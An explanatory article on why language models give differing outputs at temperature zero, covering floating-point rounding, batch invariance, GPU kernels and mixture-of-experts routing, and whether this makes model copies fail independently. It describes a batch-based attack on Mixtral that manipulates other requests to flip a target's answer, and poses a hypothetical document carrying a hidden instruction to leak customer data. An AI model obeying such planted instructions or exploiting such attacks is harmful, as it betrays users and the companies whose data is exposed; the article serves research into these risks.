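# Why language models vary at temperature zero, and whether this makes copies of a model fail independently

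## Temperature zero and the several meanings of "deterministic"

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Companies run many copies of a model at once, each a separate running instance with the same weights. Many models have a temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At temperature zero, chance should play no part, and every copy given the same prompt should return the same answer, character for character. In practice the answers differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in substance, although nobody designed them to.

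Engineers mostly treat this variation as a nuisance because it makes results hard to reproduce. It also bears on the safety question of whether copies that differ by accident are less likely to fail at the same time.

### From a prompt to a token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model runs one long calculation, called the forward pass, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy example of a customer-support model with four possible next tokens: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0).

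Logits can be negative and need not add up to one, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the toy model gives "look up the order" a probability of 0.637, escalation 0.202, clarification 0.142 and denial 0.019. The decoder, the part of the software that picks the token, then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each token has a share of that interval equal to its probability, and the decoder picks the token whose share contains the number. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the probabilities more even, so "look up the order" drops to 0.453 and denial rises to 0.079. Lowering it to 0.5 raises "look up the order" to 0.869. At T = 0.1, escalation, the second most likely option, has about one chance in 100,000.

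At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programmers treat zero as a special case. The decoder usually skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Even an exact tie need not make the output random, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, because a greedy decoder typically breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the list. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Why the API output is inconsistent*, found an apparent tie in an older model, davinci-002, which gave " Aug" and " Oct" the same probability to every digit shown. The tie-break depended on the settings but showed no randomness. In all 70 trials at temperature zero, the output began with A. When the user also narrowed the pool of candidates with a second setting, top-p, it began with O every time.

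The chosen token is added to the text, and the calculation repeats with the longer text as input. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens, and greedy decoding should select the same one on every run if the logits are the same each time. The logits should be the same, because the weights do not change while the model is in use and the forward pass is a sequence of multiplications, additions and similar steps. Some training methods add randomness on purpose, such as dropout, which sets some internal values to zero at random, but standard software switches them off once training ends.

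The expectation fails because computers round the results of arithmetic. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) grant in *Stochastic CHAOS* that greedy decoding would be repeatable on an ideal machine with infinitely precise arithmetic. On a real machine, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a very slightly different sum, and if two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can swap their order.

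### Servers and batches

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, does many calculations in parallel, and a single request would leave much of it idle. Servers therefore group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and process them together. Two copies of a model may run on different continents or briefly share a GPU as two rows of the same batch.

The size of a batch and the requests in it depend on traffic. The same prompt may share a forward pass with dozens of other users' prompts at a busy hour and run alone at night. Users can't see this, and text from one prompt does not leak into the answer to another. But the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the logits.

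### What "deterministic" refers to

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab made this its subject. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* opens with four statements that seem to contradict one another. They concern kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Paraphrased, they run:

1. Some GPU kernels are nondeterministic.
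2. Every kernel in a language model's forward pass is deterministic.
3. The forward pass of a whole server can also count as deterministic.
4. To anyone who uses that server, its results are nondeterministic.

All four are true together, because the word "input" changes its meaning on the way down the list.

The first two statements are about different kernels. In a nondeterministic kernel, many processor cores add their results to one running total in whatever order they finish, using an operation called an atomic add. The order can change from run to run, and the rounded total can change with it. The forward pass rarely needs atomic adds, since programmers can fix the order of addition in advance with little loss of speed. The common exception in language models occurs in training. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got the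 same bits every time. Getting the same result whenever the same computation runs on exactly the same inputs is called run-to-run determinism. Joshi and colleagues still list atomic operations among the causes of variation, because some libraries use them for speed. The second statement is therefore best read as a description of ordinary practice, with exceptions.

The third statement is about a server, whose input is everything it is processing. The server can be written as a function F(x, B), where x is one user's prompt and B is all the other requests in the batch. F returns the same bits whenever x, B, the hardware and the software are the same. The fourth statement is about what the user sees, and the user controls x but knows nothing about B. When the user sends x again, B has changed, so the answer may change too, even though F contains no randomness. F lacks batch invariance, the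 property that a request gets the same bits whatever else is in its batch and however large the batch is. Thinking Machines Lab considers changing batch sizes the main reason nearly all language-model services vary at temperature zero, and the same thing happens on CPUs and on Google's TPU chips.

The user's sense of "deterministic" is the one that matters for how copies behave. Two copies that receive the same prompt are two calls with the same x but usually a different B, so they can give different outputs even when the server running them is deterministic in the engineer's sense.

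Joshi and colleagues describe two standards weaker than bitwise determinism. Distributional reproducibility requires the distribution of outputs to stay the same. For example, if a model refuses a request in 90 out of 100 runs today, it should refuse at about that rate tomorrow and on other hardware, even if individual runs differ. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning or outcome stay the same, so two differently worded answers with the same conclusion count as the same.

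Copies of a model can meet one of the three standards without meeting the others. For example, two copies can differ in every sentence, and therefore in their bits, yet behave the same way by both carrying out the same harmful instruction. Counting differing texts therefore reveals little about safety until someone checks what behavior the texts represent.

Copies also differ for reasons other than arithmetic, especially when they work as agents, systems in which a model plans, uses tools and acts on the results in a loop. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation into layers: sampling, the computation on the server, the assembly of the prompt from memory and retrieved documents, the software that turns the output into actions, and the outside world of live databases and changing web pages. A seed, the number that starts a pseudo-random sequence, can make the sampling repeatable, but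 it does not stop a web page from changing, and it usually does not fix the batch in a service that someone else runs. With the prompt held fixed, the accidental variation that remains at temperature zero belongs to the second layer, the computation on the server.

### What users noticed and what providers promise

One GPT-4 user reported in *Why the API output is inconsistent* that the model gave different products for 123432 × 4234 on different runs at temperature zero. Another tried the same multiplication at a temperature just above zero and got a different answer in 2 of 20 runs. (Both products this user posted were wrong; the correct one is 522,611,088.) A third made 50 requests through OpenAI's API and got 50 identical responses. This variation is easy to miss in a small trial and depends heavily on the prompt.

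The participants also argued about causes. One suspected that OpenAI quietly replaced zero with a small positive temperature. Another thought two other explanations were far more likely. The first was that GPUs add numbers in a varying order. The second was that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a model in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so that requests in the same batch could interfere with each other. These two explanations were close to what researchers later described in detail.

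Most providers promise less than full repeatability. Anthropic warned that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0.0, in an API reference from when its leading models still accepted a temperature. Google Cloud, in *Content generation parameters*, describes responses at zero as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a label that helps developers notice changes on the server, but according to Joshi and colleagues it promised only "mostly consistent" output. Cohere is the exception, telling developers in *Temperature* that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". This is correct for greedy decoding on an ideal machine, but for a live service it would require Cohere's servers to return the same bits under any load.

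### Where temperature zero is still in use

Developers can no longer set the temperature to zero on many of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave temperature out of their requests because some values produce an error, and Claude Opus 5 has the same restriction. The change goes back at least to Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to April 16, 2026. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the removal of the sampling settings among that model's main changes. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, though the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature setting.

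OpenAI restricts temperature when a model uses reasoning, the working-out it writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove temperature from a request unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so temperature zero is unavailable on those two.

Google's newer Flash and Flash-Lite models ignore a custom temperature without raising an error, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Schmalbach points out in a blog post on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite that an application can lose a control it relied on while its requests still look valid. In Kimi, a Chinese model line, the model that supports thinking has a fixed temperature, and the others have ordinary default values.

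That leaves older models, models running with their reasoning switched off, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with any decoder. For these, temperature zero is still the usual advice for tasks that have a right answer. Anthropic recommended values near zero for analytical and multiple-choice tasks, and Cohere recommends low values for question answering and summarization. Among informal guides for programmers, derob98's *Sampling controls* recommends low temperatures for extraction, classification and code, and anoopkcn's *Temperature and sampling* recommends zero for automated pipelines and for evaluations, the tests developers use to measure a model. Automated grading, in which one model marks the output of another, is a form of classification, so the same advice applies. The sample code in a later version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the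 temperature to 0.0 when requesting machine-readable output from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

However, setting the temperature to zero in code does not guarantee greedy decoding. *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output* reports that Agno, a framework for building agents, had been treating an explicit 0 on Claude models as if the developer had left the field blank. Those requests ran at the default temperature, near 1.0, so it would have been a mistake to blame rounding for the variation in their outputs.

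So accidental variation matters most when copies decode greedily, because rounding and server load may then be the only reasons two copies with the same prompt differ. If copies sample their tokens, chance already makes them differ, and rounding adds only a little more variation. Greedy decoding suits repetitive jobs such as grading and extraction, in which a company may run thousands of copies on nearly identical inputs.

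Suppose such a company has its copies process incoming documents, and one widely circulated document contains a hidden instruction to leak customer data. On an ideal machine, copies using greedy decoding with the same prompt would all obey or all refuse. On real machines, their logits differ slightly, and a copy will occasionally write something different from the others. Does this accidental variation stop the copies from doing the same harmful thing?

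## Why the same prompt produces slightly different numbers

Two copies can compute different logits from the same prompt because computers round the result of almost every addition and a server does not always add the same numbers in the same order.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately where the point goes. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a decimal format that keeps three digits. The format can hold exactly both 3,450, as 3.45 × 10³, and 0.486, as 4.86 × 10⁻¹. But 1,230 plus 23.4 is 1,253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer keeps 1.25 × 10³, or 1,250, and drops the 3.4.

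Adding two numbers loses more precision when one is much larger than the other, so the error in a long sum depends on the order in which the terms are added. Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but floating-point addition is not. In the programming language Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) leaves no digits free to record the 0.1. Moving the brackets to give 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) produces 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, although the exact sum is zero.

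Language models commonly run in bf16, a 16-bit binary format that needs half the memory of the 32-bit format fp32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares both with fp16, another 16-bit format. Fp16 has three more bits of precision than bf16 but covers a much narrower range of sizes. The paper uses 1.00012 as an example of a number to store.

| Format | Stored bits of precision | Next number above 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
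|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 1.0078125 | 1.0 |
| fp16 | 10 | about 1.00098 | 1.0 |
| fp32 | 23 | about 1.00000012 | about 1.00012004 |

In one of their examples, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bf16 depends on the order of addition. The next value after 1 that bf16 can represent is 1.0078125, and the halfway point between them is about 1.0039. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds 0.0016 and 1.0 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

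In fp32 both orders give the same bits, but another of their examples, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, still differs in the last bits depending on the order. Higher precision makes these differences smaller and rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

### The idea that threads finish in random order

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between two runs of the same program. The usual explanation was chance differences in timing. A GPU runs thousands of threads, small streams of instructions, on a hundred or more cores. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which threads happen to finish first.

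Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the order of a sum is "determined by thread scheduling". Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from their paper as an example of what it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. The programmer Simon Willison also believed this hypothesis, but changed his mind after reading Thinking Machines Lab's reply.

The thousand repeated matrix multiplications described above gave the same bits every time because the forward pass normally contains no atomic adds, so thread order is not the cause of the variation. Programmers can avoid atomic adds in two ways. Suppose a GPU with 100 cores has to add up lists of 100 numbers. If the batch contains 500 lists, each core can take whole lists and add each one from beginning to end, without coordinating with the others. If there is only one list, five cores can add 20 numbers each, and a final step can add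 the five partial sums in a fixed order. Both methods give the same rounding on every run.

According to NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), a given version of the company's matrix-multiplication library produces the same bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. The guarantee does not hold in a few cases, such as when a program runs several streams of work at once or turns on a faster mode that uses atomic adds.

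Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) still give the older explanation in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. Among the sources of variation, they list split-K, a technique that divides one long sum among several cores, and they write that the order in which the partial sums are combined depends on thread scheduling. But according to NVIDIA's documentation, its own library always combines the partial sums in the same way.

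Both descriptions can be correct, because programmers can write split-K either way. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran each version 50 times on the same inputs, for six matrix shapes on three types of GPU. With atomic adds, all 50 runs gave different results for 15 of the 18 combinations of shape and GPU. With a fixed order, each combination gave the same result every time. The fixed order was also 4.2% faster at the median, so there is little reason to choose atomic adds. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which concerns GPU kernels written by language models, calls unordered atomic adds uncommon when modern models run.

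The measurements by Yuan and colleagues don't depend on their explanation. They compared twelve setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and all three factors affect the order in which numbers are added, even without randomness.

### How server load changes the rounding

For most kernels, the order of addition is fixed for a given batch size but differs between batch sizes. Modern servers use continuous batching, which means they add new requests and remove finished ones between tokens, so the batch size can change many times while a copy writes a single answer.

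Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate the next step with a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on a GPU with two cores. Suppose that the row is 1,000, 4, 3 and 3, and that the computer keeps three digits:

- If the row is alone in the batch, one core would sit idle, so the kernel splits the row in half. One core adds 1,000 + 4 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000. The other adds 3 + 3 and gets 6. Together they make 1,006, which rounds to 1,010.
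- If the batch has four rows, both cores have enough to do, so each takes whole rows and adds from left to right. It rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then 1,003 to 1,000, then 1,003 to 1,000 again. The result is 1,000.

The same row gives 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one, although neither calculation involves any randomness.

Batch invariance, under which a request gets the same bits in any batch, would rule this out. Zhao and colleagues put it in symbols, writing F_n for a kernel that processes a batch of n requests, X = (x_1, …, x_n). For any two batches X and X′ of any sizes n and m,

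x_i = x′_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j

Ordinary kernels lack this property because their programmers wanted speed at every batch size. Splitting rows keeps cores from sitting idle in a small batch but adds unnecessary work in a large one.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied the first row alone by that same second matrix. The two results for the first row should have been equal, but they differed by as much as 1,669.25. Repeating the test on the same hardware and software gives the same discrepancy. The test makes the error look large because it adds products of up to a million that mostly cancel out. PyTorch is a software library used for many language models, and its *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that the first element of a batched multiplication may not match, bit for bit, the same multiplication done separately.

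Many steps of a forward pass process each number separately, so batch size does not affect them. Three operations add up long lists of numbers, and the batch affects each of them differently.

### Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention

RMSNorm is the simplest of the three. It rescales the list of numbers that represents a token to keep the values within a convenient range, which requires averaging their squares. The usual kernel gives each token's list to one core. In a larger batch, each core works through more lists, one after another, but still adds the squares within each list in the same order. When a batch is so small that there are more cores than lists, a fast kernel splits each list among several cores, which changes the order of addition, as in the example with four numbers.

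Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the output is a sum of products. In one layer of an eight-billion-parameter model that Cooper and colleagues tested, each sum has 14,336 terms. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and normally assigns each tile to one core, which computes the tile's sums from beginning to end. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, divided into tiles of 128 by 128, has 64 tiles. The H100, an NVIDIA GPU common in data centers, has 114 cores in the version they used, so 50 cores would be idle. Split-K uses the idle cores by splitting each sum into pieces. When Cooper and colleagues split the same sums into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, they got five different outputs for every matrix shape they tried.

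The result also depends on the number format of the partial sums. A GPU normally keeps a running total in fp32 and rounds it to 16 bits once, at the end. For extra speed, PyTorch by default allows some GPUs to round the intermediate totals of a bf16 matrix multiplication as well. A sum split into several pieces can then be rounded to bf16's coarse precision several times.

Batch size also affects which instruction the GPU uses. Fast matrix multiplication relies on tensor cores, circuits that multiply and add a whole block of numbers at once. Some of their instructions handle a block 256 numbers long. A batch of 32 would leave most of that block unused, so a fast kernel switches to an instruction for smaller blocks. For a single request, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores. Each instruction may add its products in a different internal order, so switching can change the result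 even if the kernel does not split the sum.

Cooper and colleagues used cuBLAS to compute the same row at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64. On every matrix shape and GPU they tested, eleven of the twelve batch sizes gave different bits from the row computed alone. Yuan and colleagues found that probabilities varied more with smaller batches. They thought this was counterintuitive and attributed it to longer chains of sequential steps. Another possible cause is that some kernels split their sums mainly when batches are small.

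Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, has more ways to vary. For each earlier token, the model stores a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its content. Attention compares the current token with all the keys, then takes a weighted sum of the values across the whole text so far. The server keeps the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step.

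A server processes the prompt's tokens together during prefill, then writes the answer one token at a time during decode. Each request has only one current token during decode, which gives the GPU little to do in parallel. Kernels therefore often divide the stored keys and values among several cores, a technique called split-KV. For example, four cores might each take 250 of 1,000 stored tokens. If more requests arrive, the GPU can stay busy with fewer pieces per request, so the kernel may divide the same 1,000 tokens differently.

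How the tokens are divided between cached and new can also alter the sum. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel treats the two groups separately, it splits the sum into five blocks, three for the cached tokens (32, 32 and 16) and two for the new ones (32 and 16). If the same 128 tokens are all new, it splits the sum into four full blocks.

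Other users' requests partly determine which of these cases arises. Many servers use chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them alongside other requests to limit waiting times. Where the prompt is split can depend on how much room the other requests leave. Servers also reuse cached keys and values when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, but they delete old entries when memory runs short. In the function F(x, B) used above for a server, B therefore has to include some of the server's recent history as well as the requests it is processing now.

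Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often these changes affect the final numbers. They ran two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, in bf16 on one GPU, using the default settings of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used server programs. They changed one aspect of execution at a time and compared the full lists of logits for the next token. They counted two lists as a match only if every bit agreed.

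| What changed | vLLM, Llama | SGLang, Llama | vLLM, Gemma | SGLang, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 177 of 296 | 156 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 81 of 296 |
| Division of the prompt into chunks | 49 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 |
| Token processed in prefill or in decode | 53 of 384 | 59 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reuse of cached text | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

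Changing the batch left every bit of the logits unchanged in about 60% of the comparisons for Llama on vLLM, but in only about 24% of those for Gemma. So two copies often compute exactly the same logits, but how often depends on the model and the software. Switching between prefill and decode had a much stronger effect. This matters for long conversations and for agents, because a server that has deleted an earlier answer from its cache must process that answer again as part of the prompt.

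These counts include differences of any size, even a change in the last bit of one logit. A change that small can alter the text only if the two highest logits are nearly equal.

### What the other requests contribute

Most of these kernels have a weaker property, position invariance. If the requests in a batch are reordered but its shape stays the same, each request still produces the same bits. Zhao and colleagues write this as F_n(PX) = P·F_n(X), where P is any reordering of the batch. In the software they examined, RMSNorm and matrix multiplication are position-invariant but not batch-invariant. Attention has both properties without split-KV and neither with it. A few matrix-multiplication kernels also lack position invariance, because they split the sums for different tiles at different points to spread the work evenly.

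With a position-invariant kernel, a prompt's place in the batch doesn't affect its result. The other requests then affect rounding only through their number and length, which determine the batch's shape. Two identical servers that receive the same prompt in batches of the same shape therefore make the same rounding errors on it, even if the other requests have different content.

### Differences in hardware and software

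Load can change from one token to the next. A copy's hardware and software also affect the order of addition, but they change much less often, so two copies may differ in them for as long as they run.

Large models often need several GPUs for one copy. In tensor parallelism, the most common arrangement within a single machine, each GPU holds part of every layer's weights. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing them. In a column-parallel layer, each GPU computes complete sums for its own share of the outputs, so the number of GPUs has no effect on the order of addition. In a row-parallel layer, each GPU computes only part of every sum, and the GPUs then add the parts together:

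XW = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2 + … + X_CW_C

Here X is the input, W is the weight matrix and C is the number of GPUs. Changing C changes where the sum is split, even if the kernels on each GPU are batch-invariant. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, using one, two, four and eight GPUs. All four settings produced different outputs, and accuracy varied by more than 4%. Two other ways of dividing the work cause fewer problems. If each GPU holds a complete model and handles some of the requests, adding GPUs has the same effect as changing the batch size. If each GPU holds different layers, the number of GPUs has no effect.

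The type of GPU matters partly because different types have different numbers of cores. NVIDIA's A100, H100 and L40S have 108, 114 and 142 cores in the versions that Cooper and colleagues tested. A common rule for keeping all the cores busy divided the same sum into 2 pieces on the A100, 16 on the H100 and 8 on the L40S. The outputs differed between GPU types for four of the six matrix shapes.

Tensor cores also do arithmetic differently from one generation to the next. NVIDIA does not officially document these differences, so researchers have worked out the details by feeding in carefully chosen numbers. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the process for the A100's generation. These tensor cores multiply with extra internal precision, add the products in groups, cut off the digits that do not fit instead of rounding them, and convert to the output format only at the end. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA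 Tensor Cores* (2025) lists such features for eleven GPUs.

Cooper and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping the order of addition fixed. With the GPUs' ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published standard, all nine test multiplications gave the same bits on all three GPU types. With tensor cores, the A100 and L40S results still matched in all nine tests, but the H100 results differed from both every time because the H100 uses a different instruction.

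In the full test, with three small models in bf16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each test set produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single type, repeated runs differed in at most about 25% of comparisons. Hardware probably matters less on a live service than this contrast suggests. Requiring every pair of GPU types to agree is a stricter test than comparing repeated runs, and the batch size stayed at 32, whereas in real use it varies with traffic.

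Even identical GPUs can end up with different kernels. Some software uses autotuning, which times several versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. If two versions are almost equally fast, small timing fluctuations determine which one it keeps. Cooper and colleagues repeated the same search three times on one A100, and the selected version changed for one of nine matrix shapes. If the versions split their sums differently, chance affects a copy's rounding once, during the search, and the copy then rounds the same way until the next search.

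Software updates can also change the numbers slightly. NVIDIA promises identical bits only within one version of its library, and PyTorch doesn't guarantee them across releases, platforms or even individual changes to its code. A provider that updates its servers gradually may therefore be running copies of one model that round differently at the same time. NVIDIA also warns that in some of its routines, the number of threads or a matrix's layout in memory can change the bits.

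Differences between machines can also come from the prompt itself. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so Cooper and colleagues found that tests running past midnight gave the model different prompts. This raised the apparent disagreement between GPU types by up to 37.6 percentage points on prompts that would otherwise have shown none. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

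The same model may also run on chips from several companies. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and users ordinarily can't tell which handled a request. In a report on a series of faults, quoted by InfoQ (2025), Anthropic wrote that each platform needs its own optimizations but is held to "strict equivalence standards". Since even two generations of NVIDIA chips can produce numbers that differ in their last bits, those standards presumably concern the quality of the answers rather than exact equality. One of the faults, much more serious than a rounding difference, was an error in the compiler for Google's chips, the software that translates a program into the chip's own instructions. It affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, but would not have affected a copy running on another company's chips.

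## How mixture-of-experts routing adds to the variation

The rounding differences described so far occur in every language model, but most of the measurements come from small dense models, which use all their weights on every token. The strongest open models now use a different design, called a mixture of experts. Li and Wicker (2026) report in *Variational Routing* that every open model in the top fifty on LMArena, a public leaderboard, was of this type. In these models, a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different weights. In some versions of the design, other users' requests can also change which weights a token goes through, even without rounding differences.

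### Inside the layer

A language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with several networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. This gives the model more weights without a proportional increase in computation. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion per token.

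Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, set out the calculation for Qwen3, a family of open models. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

s = xW_r

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_{j in S} exp(s_j) for each expert i in S

y = Σ_{i in S} g_i E_i(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, W_r holds the router's weights, and s contains one score per expert. S is the set of K experts with the highest scores, and only these experts process the token. The router turns their scores into weights g_i that add up to one, and the layer's output y is the weighted sum of those experts' outputs.

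Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.999 and −1.0, and the router picks the two with the highest scores. It picks experts 1 and 2 and gives them weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If rounding raises the third score from 0.999 to 1.001, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and about 27% of the output now comes from a different network. If expert 2's score had moved by the same 0.002 without changing the selection, the weights would have shifted by less than 0.001.

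### Competition for places

Many early designs limited how many tokens each expert could accept. Developers often place the experts on different GPUs, and without a limit one popular expert could hold up all the others. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual rule for the limit:

capacity = round(K × C × N / M)

N is the number of tokens in the batch, M is the number of experts, and C is a factor that allows for some imbalance.

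Suppose a layer with two experts receives two requests, A and B, with two tokens each. With K = 1 and C = 1, each expert has room for two tokens. The router works through the batch in order, so if all four tokens score highest for expert 1, A's tokens take both places. Some systems would then send B's tokens to expert 2. Others would drop them, so they skip the experts and pass to the next layer unchanged.

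If A is replaced with a request whose tokens the router sends to expert 2, B's tokens get places at expert 1, and B's output changes even though B's text is the same. Exact arithmetic would not prevent this. With ordinary kernels, usually only the number and length of the other requests affect B's output, but here their content does too.

The order of requests in the batch also matters, since B would keep its places if it came first. When each token goes to two experts, even the first request can lose places to later ones, because the router assigns every token's first choice before any token's second. Copies that receive the same prompt in the same batch would be particularly likely to compete for places, since identical tokens are routed to the same experts.

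Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this to attack Mixtral. Their target prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", for which the model's most likely next token was "2", with a probability of 25.9%. They put the target last in a batch of eight requests, 96 tokens in all, and limited each expert to 38 tokens, although Mixtral has no such limit by default. Then they changed the other seven requests at random, keeping the changes that made "2" less likely. After 60 rounds, those requests had filled one expert and displaced the only token that the target had been sending there. Together with the resulting changes in later layers, this made "1" the most likely answer. The attack failed when the target came first in the batch or when each expert could hold at least half of the batch's tokens.

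### The GPT-4 hypothesis

Google DeepMind researchers described the side effect before anyone demonstrated an attack. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new kind of layer for image recognition and noted a drawback of existing ones: when tokens from different inputs compete for limited places, the same input can give different outputs in different batches, and only repeating the whole batch is sure to give the same result.

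In an August 2023 blog post, Sherman Chann used the DeepMind paragraph to explain why GPT-4's answers varied. Chann sent the same prompt repeatedly to several OpenAI models at temperature zero, and GPT-4 gave more distinct answers than the older models. Because GPT-4 was rumored to be a mixture of experts, Chann inferred that competition for experts caused the variation.

The measurement doesn't distinguish this explanation from rounding, since both produce several distinct answers to one prompt. A better test would have kept the batch's size fixed and changed only the content of the other requests, but outsiders couldn't control OpenAI's batches. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture or said whether its servers dropped tokens. The inference was reasonable in 2023, when many published designs had capacity limits. But variation at temperature zero does not show that a model is a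 mixture of experts, because dense models also vary.

### Whether servers still drop tokens

Open models have largely moved away from dropping tokens. *OpenMoE* (2024) still describes a model with a fixed capacity, in which tokens late in a sequence are dropped if earlier ones have filled an expert. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that its much larger model drops no tokens in training or in use. The developers adjust the router during training to spread the work evenly, and balance the load again at deployment. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes adding a capacity limit to speed up models already in use, and contrasts this with "traditional inference", which has none. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, describes many models in production as "dropless".

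None of this shows what companies with closed models do. Dependence on the batch's content could also return because of how servers load experts. A server has to load the weights of every expert that any token in the batch needs, and according to *XShare* (2026), a batch of 32 tokens can need 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 can need 95%. XShare therefore selects experts for the batch as a whole. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) lets a token use additional experts that the server is already loading for other tokens. On a server that used such a method, a request's experts would depend by design on the other requests in its batch.

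### Near-ties in the router

When tokens don't compete for experts, the router chooses each token's experts from that token's scores alone. Rounding can still change the choice if the lowest-scoring expert selected and the highest-scoring one rejected have almost the same score.

Such near-ties are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between those two scores in two open models, OLMoE (64 experts per layer) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts per layer). The median gap was between 0.047 and 0.078, and 62% to 79% of decisions had a gap of at most 0.1. The routers ran in bf16, in which neighboring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so some gaps were close to the smallest the format can represent in that range, and exact ties were possible.

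In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) added random noise to the input of each layer of a three-billion-parameter IBM model to test how easily the router's choice of experts changes. Li measured the overlap between the experts chosen with and without noise, where 1 means the same set and 0 means no expert in common. The overlap fell markedly once the noise level reached 0.005. The least stable layers were in several separate groups, most notably the last four layers.

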